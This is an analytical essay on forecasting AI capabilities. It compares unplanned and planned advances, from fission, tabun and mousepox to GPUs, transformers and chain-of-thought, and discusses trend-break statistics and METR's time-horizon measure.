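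Expert opinion moved quickly after Hahn and Strassmann published. Early in 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. By the spring, experiments in Paris and New York had confirmed that splitting uranium released additional neutrons. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need far less material than most physicists had assumed.

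From then on, the work was deliberate. The US Army took charge of the American bomb project in 1942, and at its peak the project employed more than 100,000 people. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery, and the United States used two against Japan the following month. The bomb was, weight for weight, more than a thousand times as powerful as TNT. Nobody could have predicted that jump from a trend line for the power of explosives, which would have shown only slow improvement until then.

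In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. But watching a planned project does not guarantee a good forecast. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for that test.

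### Nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for better insecticides. In December 1936 he made a compound, later called tabun, that killed insects extremely well. A few weeks later, exposure to a tiny amount made him and his assistant ill for about three weeks. The Nazi government required companies to report inventions of possible military value, so the army soon learned of the compound. Schrader and his colleagues discovered a second nerve agent, sarin, in 1938.

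There had been a hint of the danger in 1932, when two chemists at the University of Berlin described the unpleasant effects of related compounds on themselves. Still, there is little sign that anyone expected research on insecticides to produce the next major chemical weapon. Armies had introduced chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas between 1915 and 1917, but nothing much deadlier had followed in almost two decades, so a forecaster extrapolating from this record in 1935 would have had good reason to think that progress had stalled.

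Here too, a large planned project followed the discovery. Germany began building a tabun factory in 1940, started production in 1942, and made about 12,000 tonnes by the end of the war, but never used the stockpile. The first confirmed use of a nerve agent in battle came in 1984, more than 47 years after Schrader's discovery, when Iraq attacked Iranian troops with tabun.

The Allies largely failed to notice the German programme for several years. In 1943 a captured German chemist told British interrogators about the new weapon, but his report had little effect. The Allies grasped what Germany had only when they captured its munitions in 1945. German officials, meanwhile, wrongly took the lack of American publications on related compounds as a sign that the Allies had nerve agents too. Flyorov had used similar evidence, a lack of journal publications, to reach the right conclusion about the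 atomic bomb.

In the early 1950s, a search for insecticides again led to a nerve agent. Chemists at the British company ICI found a compound that proved too poisonous to people to remain on sale. British government scientists took an interest in it, and research on the same family of compounds led to VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. Nobody could have been expected to foresee Schrader's discovery, but after it, a forecaster would have had good reason to expect that a search for insecticides might produce another nerve agent.

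### Mousepox

Plagues of mice regularly damage crops in Australia. In the late 1990s, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were trying to develop a virus that would spread among mice and make them infertile. They altered the mousepox virus, which does not infect people, in a way they hoped would strengthen the contraceptive effect. Instead, the altered virus killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox. It also killed about half of the mice they had vaccinated.

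The researchers published their results in 2001 and drew attention to the risk. They worried mainly about what the result might imply for related viruses that infect humans, especially smallpox.

The team had not expected this outcome, but later that year the virologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in the same journal that earlier published experiments had given enough reason to predict it. They had the benefit of hindsight, and could not show that anyone had predicted it in time. Their argument still suggests that the information was available, and that the missing step was to ask whether a project meant to reduce fertility could also make a virus more lethal.

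No trend line would have prompted that question, because the project measured its progress by how many mice became infertile, and a graph of fertility would not have shown whether vaccinated mice would survive. A benchmark could miss an ability in the same way, because it only tracks the abilities its designers chose to test.

No one is known to have used the finding to make a weapon, but in 2003 an American team reported that it had deliberately made an even deadlier mousepox virus as part of work on defences against biological attack. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the earlier virus already existed when its makers discovered how dangerous it was.

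### A planned success

NASA found a way to reach the Moon through a deliberate search. When President John F. Kennedy announced the goal of landing a man there in May 1961, American astronauts had spent a total of 15 minutes in space. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed eight years and two months later, within Kennedy's deadline.

The Apollo programme was relatively easy to follow. Outsiders could read NASA's budget, watch it test rockets, and see astronauts practise on the Mercury and Gemini flights the manoeuvres they would need later. The published plan was a better guide to what would happen than the record of past launches. The first American satellite, in 1958, weighed about 14 kilograms, and less than ten years later a Saturn V rocket put more than 100 tonnes into orbit. Extrapolating from the early launches would have predicted this poorly, because they could not have reflected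 Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon or the money that followed it.

Apollo also built on work done for other purposes. The rockets that carried the Mercury and Gemini astronauts were modified military missiles, and many of the engineers behind the Saturn V had earlier built missiles for Germany or the US Army. This military work had advanced rocketry enough for a deliberate programme to reach the Moon. That fits Stanley's view that planning works when a goal is about one stepping stone away, though Apollo needed so many new machines that calling it one step is a stretch.

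### The stories that get retold

Fission, tabun and mousepox are memorable partly because they are surprising, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often unplanned discoveries happen. People rarely retell the story of insecticide research that produced only an insecticide. According to Yaqub, Merton distrusted many of the anecdotes he collected and thought some were exaggerated or legends. He wrote reminders in the margins to check them, but never resolved most of these. Yaqub needed examples only to build his categories, so he required only that each be plausible.

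Selection also makes it easy to confuse the share of dangerous discoveries that are accidental with the chance that a civilian project will produce one. If 10,000 civilian research projects produce three dangerous discoveries by accident, and ten weapons projects also produce three, half of the dangerous discoveries are accidents. Yet a civilian project has only a 0.03% chance of producing one, compared with 30% for a weapons project. Someone who studies only the six discoveries will conclude that accidents are common, while someone who follows individual civilian projects will conclude that they are extremely rare. Both are right, because there are far more civilian projects than weapons projects.

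These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. To estimate them, a researcher would need a list of dangerous technologies chosen without regard to how they began. The list would include some technologies that people set out to build, such as the hydrogen bomb, which physicists were discussing by 1942 and the United States tested in 1952 after years of work towards it. Project Hindsight studied weapons, but its teams traced the origins of components and improvements, not of whole new kinds of weapon. We therefore know from the histories that a dangerous technology can come from work with another aim, but we can't use them to estimate what share of dangerous technologies do.

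### How much warning came after the discovery

The cases are more informative about the period after the surprise:

| Discovery | Until the dangerous product existed | Until first known use |
|---|---|---|
| Fission, December 1938 | About 6½ years (first bomb test) | Less than 7 years |
| Tabun, December 1936 | None, but more than 5 years to mass production | More than 47 years |
| Altered mousepox virus, published 2001 | None | No known use as a weapon |

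Fission is the clearest example of an unplanned discovery followed by planned development that outsiders could watch. Hahn and Strassmann published their result, so physicists in several countries knew what to look for, and a bomb required factories too large to hide completely. Tabun also went from unplanned discovery to planned development, but the Allies had little warning because the discovery was secret and they did not know there was anything to look for. With mousepox, discovery and development happened together. Turning the result into a threat to people would have taken further work, but that work might have needed only a laboratory.

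An unplanned discovery can still leave years to prepare if much building remains to be done and outsiders hear about the discovery, but neither condition is safe to assume for AI. If a developer finds an unexpected ability in a trained model, the situation is closer to mousepox than to the atomic bomb, because the model already exists and people may be using it. There is more time if the ability becomes dangerous only with further training or special tools, provided that someone has tested for it and shared the results.

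## Which of the main advances in AI were unplanned?

Four of the developments behind today's language models were partly unplanned, though less so than the common description of them as happy accidents suggests. Chips made for video games became the hardware for training neural networks. A network that predicted text learned to recognise sentiment, a design for translation programs became the basis of chatbots, and users of GPT-3 found that it did better at arithmetic if it worked step by step. However, the original papers mostly show people who knew what they wanted.

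### Graphics chips

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles complicated instructions well but works through them more or less one at a time. A graphics chip does many simple calculations at once, because it was designed to calculate the colours of millions of pixels in a game. It can also multiply tables quickly, because each entry in the result can be calculated separately.

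Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better than their rivals. Most of the algorithms for deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to train such networks. In essays from the 1980s, researchers argued that neural networks would need hardware that did many calculations in parallel. Several groups built special machines, but these failed commercially because few people wanted to buy them. Sales to gamers later funded the development of suitable chips, which researchers could not have afforded themselves.

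By 2004 a few researchers were running neural networks on graphics chips, and in 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that made its chips much easier to use for calculations other than graphics. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming cards. It won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Hooker notes that a Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

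Hooker calls the use of graphics chips for neural networks a "hardware fluke", and Joel Lehman, in an interview on the podcast Thinking Machines, gives the chips as an example of a stepping stone that someone laid for another purpose. The chips' designers were aiming at graphics, but Krizhevsky and his colleagues set out to recognise images and succeeded. Companies have since designed chips specifically for neural networks.

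### A unit that tracked sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one character at a time, updating 4,096 internal numbers as it went. Once it had trained for a month, the researchers used those numbers as the input to a simple classifier that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier got 91.8% right, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system.

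The researchers fitted the classifier with a method that discouraged it from using numbers it did not need, and they noticed that it used very few. One number turned out to carry nearly all the information. A cut-off on that number alone correctly classified 92.3% of a set of longer film reviews, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 numbers. When the researchers held the number at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively.

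OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that its researchers "were very surprised" by their result. Radford and colleagues wanted a network that would learn to represent sentiment without labelled examples, and they chose Amazon reviews because the text resembled the reviews they would test it on. This contradicts the usual retelling, in which nobody was looking for sentiment. They had not expected to find sentiment represented in a single unit. The case is closer to Goodyear's rubber than to the mustard gas accident, since they reached their goal in an unexpected form.

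OpenAI concluded that training large networks to predict what comes next might be a good way to learn useful representations in general. It also suggested training on more varied text, because the network did badly on anything unlike a review. Radford and other colleagues deliberately followed this up, and released GPT 14 months later, in June 2018. They first trained GPT to predict text from thousands of unpublished books, then adapted it to particular tasks. It set records on 9 of the 12 tasks they studied.

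### The transformer

GPT used a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The best translation systems of the time mostly read a sentence in order, so the calculation for each word had to wait for the previous one. This made poor use of graphics chips, which can do many calculations at once.

The transformer handles all the words of its input together. For each word it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key to decide how much each word matters, and then takes a weighted average of the values:

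attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. If a word has scores of 2 and 0 with two words, for example, they get weights of 88% and 12%.

Vaswani and colleagues wanted better and faster translation, and they achieved both. Their larger model scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a combination of several models that had taken more than three times as much computation to train. They also tried the transformer on grammatical analysis, where it beat all but one earlier system, and wrote that they planned to apply it to images, audio and video. They did not predict chatbots, but other people's use of the transformer on other problems was not accidental.

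### Step-by-step reasoning

The fourth story has the most accidental beginning. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does a fixed amount of calculation for each one. A model that writes out its working before answering a sum therefore does more calculation than one that answers immediately, and it can refer back to the steps it has written.

OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Within weeks, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model, were asking its characters to solve mathematical problems, and some found that the answers improved when a character explained each step. Other users experimented more systematically. The forum post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* describes leading the model through a procedure written as a dialogue. Its author told a commenter that finding the right prompts had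 been so hard that he "almost quit several times". OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text, not to reason step by step, and the AI Dungeon players were mostly using it for entertainment.

From then on, the published work was deliberate. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write their working in a "scratchpad" before answering, with the aim of making them better at calculations with many steps. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer. For computer programs, it wrote out each line in the order the program would run it, with the values of the variables at that point.

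| Task | Answer only | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, after seeing four examples | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after further training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Real programs, small training set | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Real programs, larger training set | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The scratchpad lowered the models' scores when they had little training data, but with two more sources of data the score on real programs reached 26.6%. Nye and colleagues also tested whether the models had simply learned more from seeing the steps during training. When they trained the scratchpad models to answer directly, the advantage disappeared, so the models had to write the steps down to benefit from them.

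Two months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models needed no extra training. The researchers put eight example problems with worked solutions in front of each new question, and the model wrote out its answer in the same format. This raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, from 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. That was slightly better than a version of GPT-3 trained specifically for such problems.

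Wei and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Accuracy barely changed when the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, or when it gave its reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation did little for GSM8K, although it helped with problems that took one or two steps. The method worked only for models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored worse than when they answered directly, so someone who had tried the method only on small models would have concluded that it was useless.

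Both groups still had to supply examples of good working. Nye and colleagues had already proposed the next step, rewarding a model for correct answers and letting it learn for itself how to use the scratchpad. OpenAI released o1, a model trained on this principle, in September 2024, almost three years after the scratchpad paper. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

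OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. For each problem, the model makes several attempts, and a program gives each one a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final answer. The training then compares every attempt with the others:

advantage = (*r* − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

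Suppose one of four attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others less likely, without anyone having to write out the reasoning or mark the steps.

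DeepSeek first tried this on a model called R1-Zero, without giving it any worked examples at this stage. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and go back to try other approaches, none of which DeepSeek had specifically rewarded. The project was planned and achieved its aim of better reasoning, but it also produced behaviour that nobody had designed.

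### Advances that people aimed at

Other advances came much more directly from a stated goal. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, wanted a program that could beat the best human players at Go, which AI researchers had treated as a challenge for decades. Its program AlphaGo learned from records of expert games, improved by playing against itself, and searched ahead through possible moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. The advance was planned and the goal was public, but most people did not predict it. Many experts had thought success was at least ten years away.

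DeepMind then turned to predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists had run a contest on this problem every two years since 1994, so researchers could see how far the best programs had to go. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory measurement.

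GPT-3 itself is the third example. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's pretraining loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. With enough data and computing power, the loss is proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. The formula implies that such an increase cuts the loss by about 30%. When OpenAI published GPT-3 that May, its results were close to the extrapolated trend. But the forecast of the loss did not identify what the model would be able to do, including step-by-step arithmetic.

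### Weighing the two lists

Counting the planned and unplanned advances would settle little, because they depend on one another. AlphaGo's networks trained on graphics chips, AlphaFold's second version relied on attention, and GPT-3 was a transformer that learned by predicting text. These planned successes support Stanley and Lehman's claim that ambitious goals rest on stepping stones from elsewhere, as well as Stanley's concession that people can plan the last step. In all four supposed accidents, a deliberate effort with a clear measure of success made the discovery widely useful. Lehman acknowledged in the interview that more data and computing power alone might be enough to reach much more capable AI.

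The list of detours, like the stories of fission and tabun, includes only successes. It leaves out designs like the capsule networks Hooker describes, which were meant to correct weaknesses in how networks process images but ran poorly on graphics chips and never became central to the field.

Most people did not foresee these four advances, but the idea behind each was in print by the time developers were working on it in earnest. Researchers had asked for parallel hardware in the 1980s, although they could not have known that games would pay for it. Vaswani and colleagues said they would extend the transformer beyond text. Radford and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which a network first learned to predict text and then adapted to another task. For written reasoning, Wei and colleagues credit a 2017 paper with the idea of solving mathematical problems through a series of steps in ordinary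 language.

The initial findings are different because nobody seems to have publicly predicted that GPT-3 would do better at arithmetic if a user asked it to explain itself, or that one unit would track sentiment. People discovered both only by examining finished models. In the note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Andy Matuschak points out that chain-of-thought prompting revealed a publicly released model to be far more capable than people had thought, and suggests that reliable evaluation before release may be impossible. That conclusion may be too strong, since players had found the effect within weeks and a determined tester might have done so sooner.

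The delay before wide use was much longer:

| Advance | First public sign | Wide use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks on graphics chips | Early experiments, 2004 | Computer vision research, from late 2012 | About 8 years |
| General skills from predicting text | Sentiment result, April 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 67 months |
| Transformer | Translation paper, June 2017 | Google Search, October 2019 | 28 months |
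| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-3 users, July 2020 | DeepSeek-R1 and its rivals, January 2025 | 54 months |

These dates involve some judgement. The last delay would be more than seven years if counted from the 2017 paper on written steps. The signs are also much easier to pick out now. In its 2017 post on the sentiment result, OpenAI recommended more varied text, which proved important, but it also recommended networks that work on several timescales, which GPT didn't use.

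The 54-month delay measures how long it took to build models that reason well by default, so a forecaster worried about a dangerous capability would not have had that long to prepare. GPT-3 could already do better arithmetic on the day OpenAI released it, for anyone who knew the trick. If the hidden skill had been dangerous, the time to prepare would have been the few weeks before the first players found it. There was more warning of reasoning models. Scratchpads, chain-of-thought prompting and a published proposal for the training method all came before o1, and Reuters reported two months before o1's release that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry.

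### When AI does the research

AI systems now carry out research themselves, which could shorten these delays. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each model received eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the comparison.

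These experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, ignoring the time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate has not increased. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, so a laboratory could try about 32 lines of research with the model for what one would cost with an expert.

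These results apply mainly to the period after a discovery, when people already know what they want to improve. If half of the 50 months between the players' discovery and o1 was spent running experiments, and AI researchers had cut the computing time for that half by a factor of 2.3, the delay would have fallen to about 36 months. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems also came with a clear score. When they hid the scoring method for four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

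AI may be less help in finding unexpected approaches. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no component that was new to the literature, nor did they find one in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the test gives little evidence about whether people are more inventive. It also allowed only 40 hours of computing on one chip, and nobody could choose a different problem.

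Studies of that choice are less favourable to the models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

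The last two tests reward agreement with human researchers, so they are poor tests of detours. In early 2020, a proposal to study arithmetic by talking to characters in an adventure game would probably have scored badly on both. AI systems have an advantage in making discoveries of this kind, because they can try thousands of prompts and tools with little effort and keep whatever works. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its coding agents in a similar way.

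Jaffe and Sherburn add that AI companies may not yet be training models to choose experiments well, in which case the skill has been growing as a by-product of general progress. If companies start to train for it directly, the delay between a discovery and its development could shrink faster than the present trend implies. Outsiders could also get even less warning, because a company whose AI agents find a trick like the one GPT-3's players shared on public forums has no obligation to publish it.

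## Do unplanned advances show up as breaks in a trend?

An unplanned advance makes a forecast based on past trends wrong only if it changes the trend. Chips designed for games helped researchers train better image-recognition networks, but a forecaster cannot tell from that alone whether image-recognition scores jumped, began rising faster or continued as before.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, examined 37 technological trends for abrupt jumps, including trends in the height of the tallest structures and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the group found ten events that each brought more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and five more that each brought between ten and a hundred years of progress.

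About a third of the trends studied had at least one large jump. Grace treats that share as an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate, by extending the earlier trend until it reached the new level.

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The first, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the highest known temperature for superconductivity had risen to about 30 kelvin. A straight line through those two points rises by about a third of a kelvin a year. In 1987 physicists found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin, a temperature the line would not have reached for about another 170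 years.

How far an advance departs from a trend depends heavily on the trend's shape. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump equaled about 5,600 years of earlier progress if the progress was exponential, doubling every 500 years, or about three million years if it was linear.

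Whether an advance counts as a large jump sometimes depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steepening curve that seems to fit the warships better. Grace therefore separated jumps that were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend from 48 other events in which the trend was too short, noisy or irregular to tell.

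### Accidents without jumps, and jumps without accidents

How people reached an advance turns out to be a poor guide to whether it broke a trend:

| Advance | How people reached it | AI Impacts' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Accidental discovery, then a planned project | Large jump in power for a given weight |
| High-temperature superconductors | Deliberate search for better superconductors | Large jump in temperature |
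| First non-stop Atlantic flight | Deliberate attempt to win a prize | Large jump in crossing speed |
| Penicillin | Accidental discovery | No jump in any measure of syphilis |
| AlexNet | Planned network, on chips made for games | A few years ahead of a short trend |

Of the ten largest jumps, only nuclear weapons clearly depended on an accidental discovery, nuclear fission. In the other cases, people did roughly what they set out to do, such as building a bigger ship, a longer bridge or a gun that could hit Paris from 75 miles away. The superconductor researchers also found what they were looking for, although physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

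Penicillin is the clearest case of an accidental discovery that did not break a trend. Alexander Fleming noticed it in 1928, when a mould contaminated one of his bacterial cultures. AI Impacts looked for a jump in the treatment of syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. An older drug seems to have worked almost as well for patients who took it, but was much more unpleasant. Penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections, which AI Impacts did not measure.

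AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, but it was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which was very short. The other AI trend in the study, chess performance, was so smooth that a point four years ahead of it stood out.

A historical study that sets aside jumps of less than ten years' worth of progress can overlook changes that would matter a great deal for AI. A jump of a few years is small on the scale of a century, but a much smaller one could leave a developer behind on safety. In the invented hacking example, one year's worth of extra progress left a company six weeks to finish nine months of work.

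### How two smooth trends make a jump

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. That June, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the record speed for passenger liners.

Aeroplanes had gained speed gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it could have flown the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only short distances, so their speed had no effect on the Atlantic record. Once their range was long enough, the record rose all at once, reflecting 16 years of steady improvement in speed.

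Missiles produced an even larger jump for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start faster to go further. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, several times the speed of any aircraft in the 1950s. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957, cutting the shortest time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

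Grace points out that a forecaster could plausibly have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds and physics determined how fast a rocket had to go to cross an ocean. Someone who plotted only the fastest crossing so far would have had no warning.

An AI benchmark score can jump even when the underlying abilities improve steadily. Suppose models get steadily better at each stage of a cyberattack but still cannot complete the last one. A benchmark that counts only finished attacks would stay near zero until they can complete it, then rise abruptly. A forecaster who tracked each stage could see the rise coming if they knew which stage was holding the models back.

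### What usually surrounds a big advance

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, has described four patterns in how major technologies arrive.

The first version of a new technology is usually barely useful. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and worked for only about a month. Progress then tends to speed up, because a new device has many easy improvements left. Rapid progress often comes before the famous advance too. Lasers became the brightest artificial lights, but flashes set off by explosives had already raised the brightness record rapidly in the 1940s. Experts also tend to disagree about which approach will work until somebody succeeds.

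If AI followed these patterns, people would often see a weak version of a dangerous ability before a strong one. But there are worrying exceptions, such as the first nuclear weapons, which were devastating partly because the materials were too scarce to put into a useless prototype. Korzekwa also had not tested the patterns systematically, and he drew them from cases that had attracted attention as possible jumps.

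Some critics argue that calling an advance continuous is almost meaningless, because anyone who looks hard enough afterwards can find a measure that rose smoothly. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power. A graph of explosive power per dollar might therefore have shown no jump in 1945, but it would not have helped anyone trying to defend a city.

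Breaks in a trend are especially hard to identify in AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that judging whether a new model is a big leap or a small step requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree represents the same change in temperature. No measure of AI ability has that property. A model could jump on one benchmark and improve smoothly on another, and neither benchmark would show the true size of the improvement.

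The objection is strong against explanations made after the event, but weaker against a forecaster who picks a measure beforehand and sticks to it. That forecaster still has to choose a measure that matters for the decision, such as how often a model can break into a defended network.

### How far a smooth trend can be trusted

Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps of any size per trend for product features, such as the size of ships, but only 0.7 per trend for other measures. This may be because a single determined builder can set a record for size, whereas many people have to compete to improve an industry's overall performance. Grace leaves open whether trends are smoother when more people are trying to improve what they measure.

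Almost every manufacturer wants to cut costs, so trends in cost are a good place to look for smooth progress. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, mostly chemicals but also transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing. For each past date, they made forecasts from the few years before it, and they compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with what happened.

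They model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*),

where *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. For a measure of performance the formula is the same, but μ is positive. The shocks build up over time. If a price falls unusually far one year, the next year's change starts from the new price, and nothing pulls it back to the old line.

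To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the yearly changes over the past *m* years and adds τ times that average to the latest value. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. There will be τ new shocks, which together have a variance of τ*K*². The estimated average is also uncertain, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the average by τ turns this into τ²*K*²/*m*. Adding the two gives

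error variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

With six years of past changes, the typical error after one year is √(1 + 1/6) = 1.1 times *K*. After five years it is √(5 + 25/6) = 3.0 times *K*.

The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, and *K* was about 0.15. A five-year forecast based on six yearly changes would put the price at 61% of its present level, with a typical range of 39% to 96%. That range is too narrow because good years tended to follow good years in the real data, which made the squared errors about twice as large as this simple version of the model predicts. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones for forecasts of up to 20 years.

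Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Among the fastest, *K* was typically around three-quarters of a year's progress. If AI behaves similarly, the simple formula gives a typical error of about ten months of progress for a forecast one year ahead, and more than two years of progress for a forecast five years ahead. Errors of this size can occur without any jump or change in the trend.

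Tracking the causes of progress may not improve forecasts much. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) forecast the costs of 51 products from the total amount ever produced, because people learn by producing. These forecasts were about as accurate as forecasts based on time alone, since production usually grew at a steady rate. A forecaster would have more reason to track production, or the computing power used for AI, if its growth rate were likely to change.

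### What the model assumes about breaks

The model treats the average rate of progress and the size of the shocks as constant. Farmer and Lafond's data contained several breaks in the trend, but they did not model these separately, and the breaks added to the errors they measured. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make the technologies unpredictable.

A single jump fits the model reasonably well as one very large shock, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. A lasting change in the rate is harder to handle. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, a forecaster who averages the last six years of changes will have raised the estimated rate by only a sixth after one year, and by half after three.

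Such a change is also difficult to recognise early. After a year at double speed, a technology is one year ahead of its old trend, hardly more than the typical forecast error of ten months over one year, so a forecaster could easily attribute the lead to chance. After five years the lead is five years, about twice the typical error over that period, but by then the warning is of little use.

Farmer and Lafond measured how quickly existing products became cheaper, and dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement. Their results therefore cannot show how predictably a new capability, including a dangerous one, appears for the first time.

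### The time horizon of AI models

The best-known trend in AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to express a model's ability in human terms.

METR asks skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

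probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for combining benchmarks. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds at one-hour tasks two-thirds of the time and at four-hour tasks one-third of the time.

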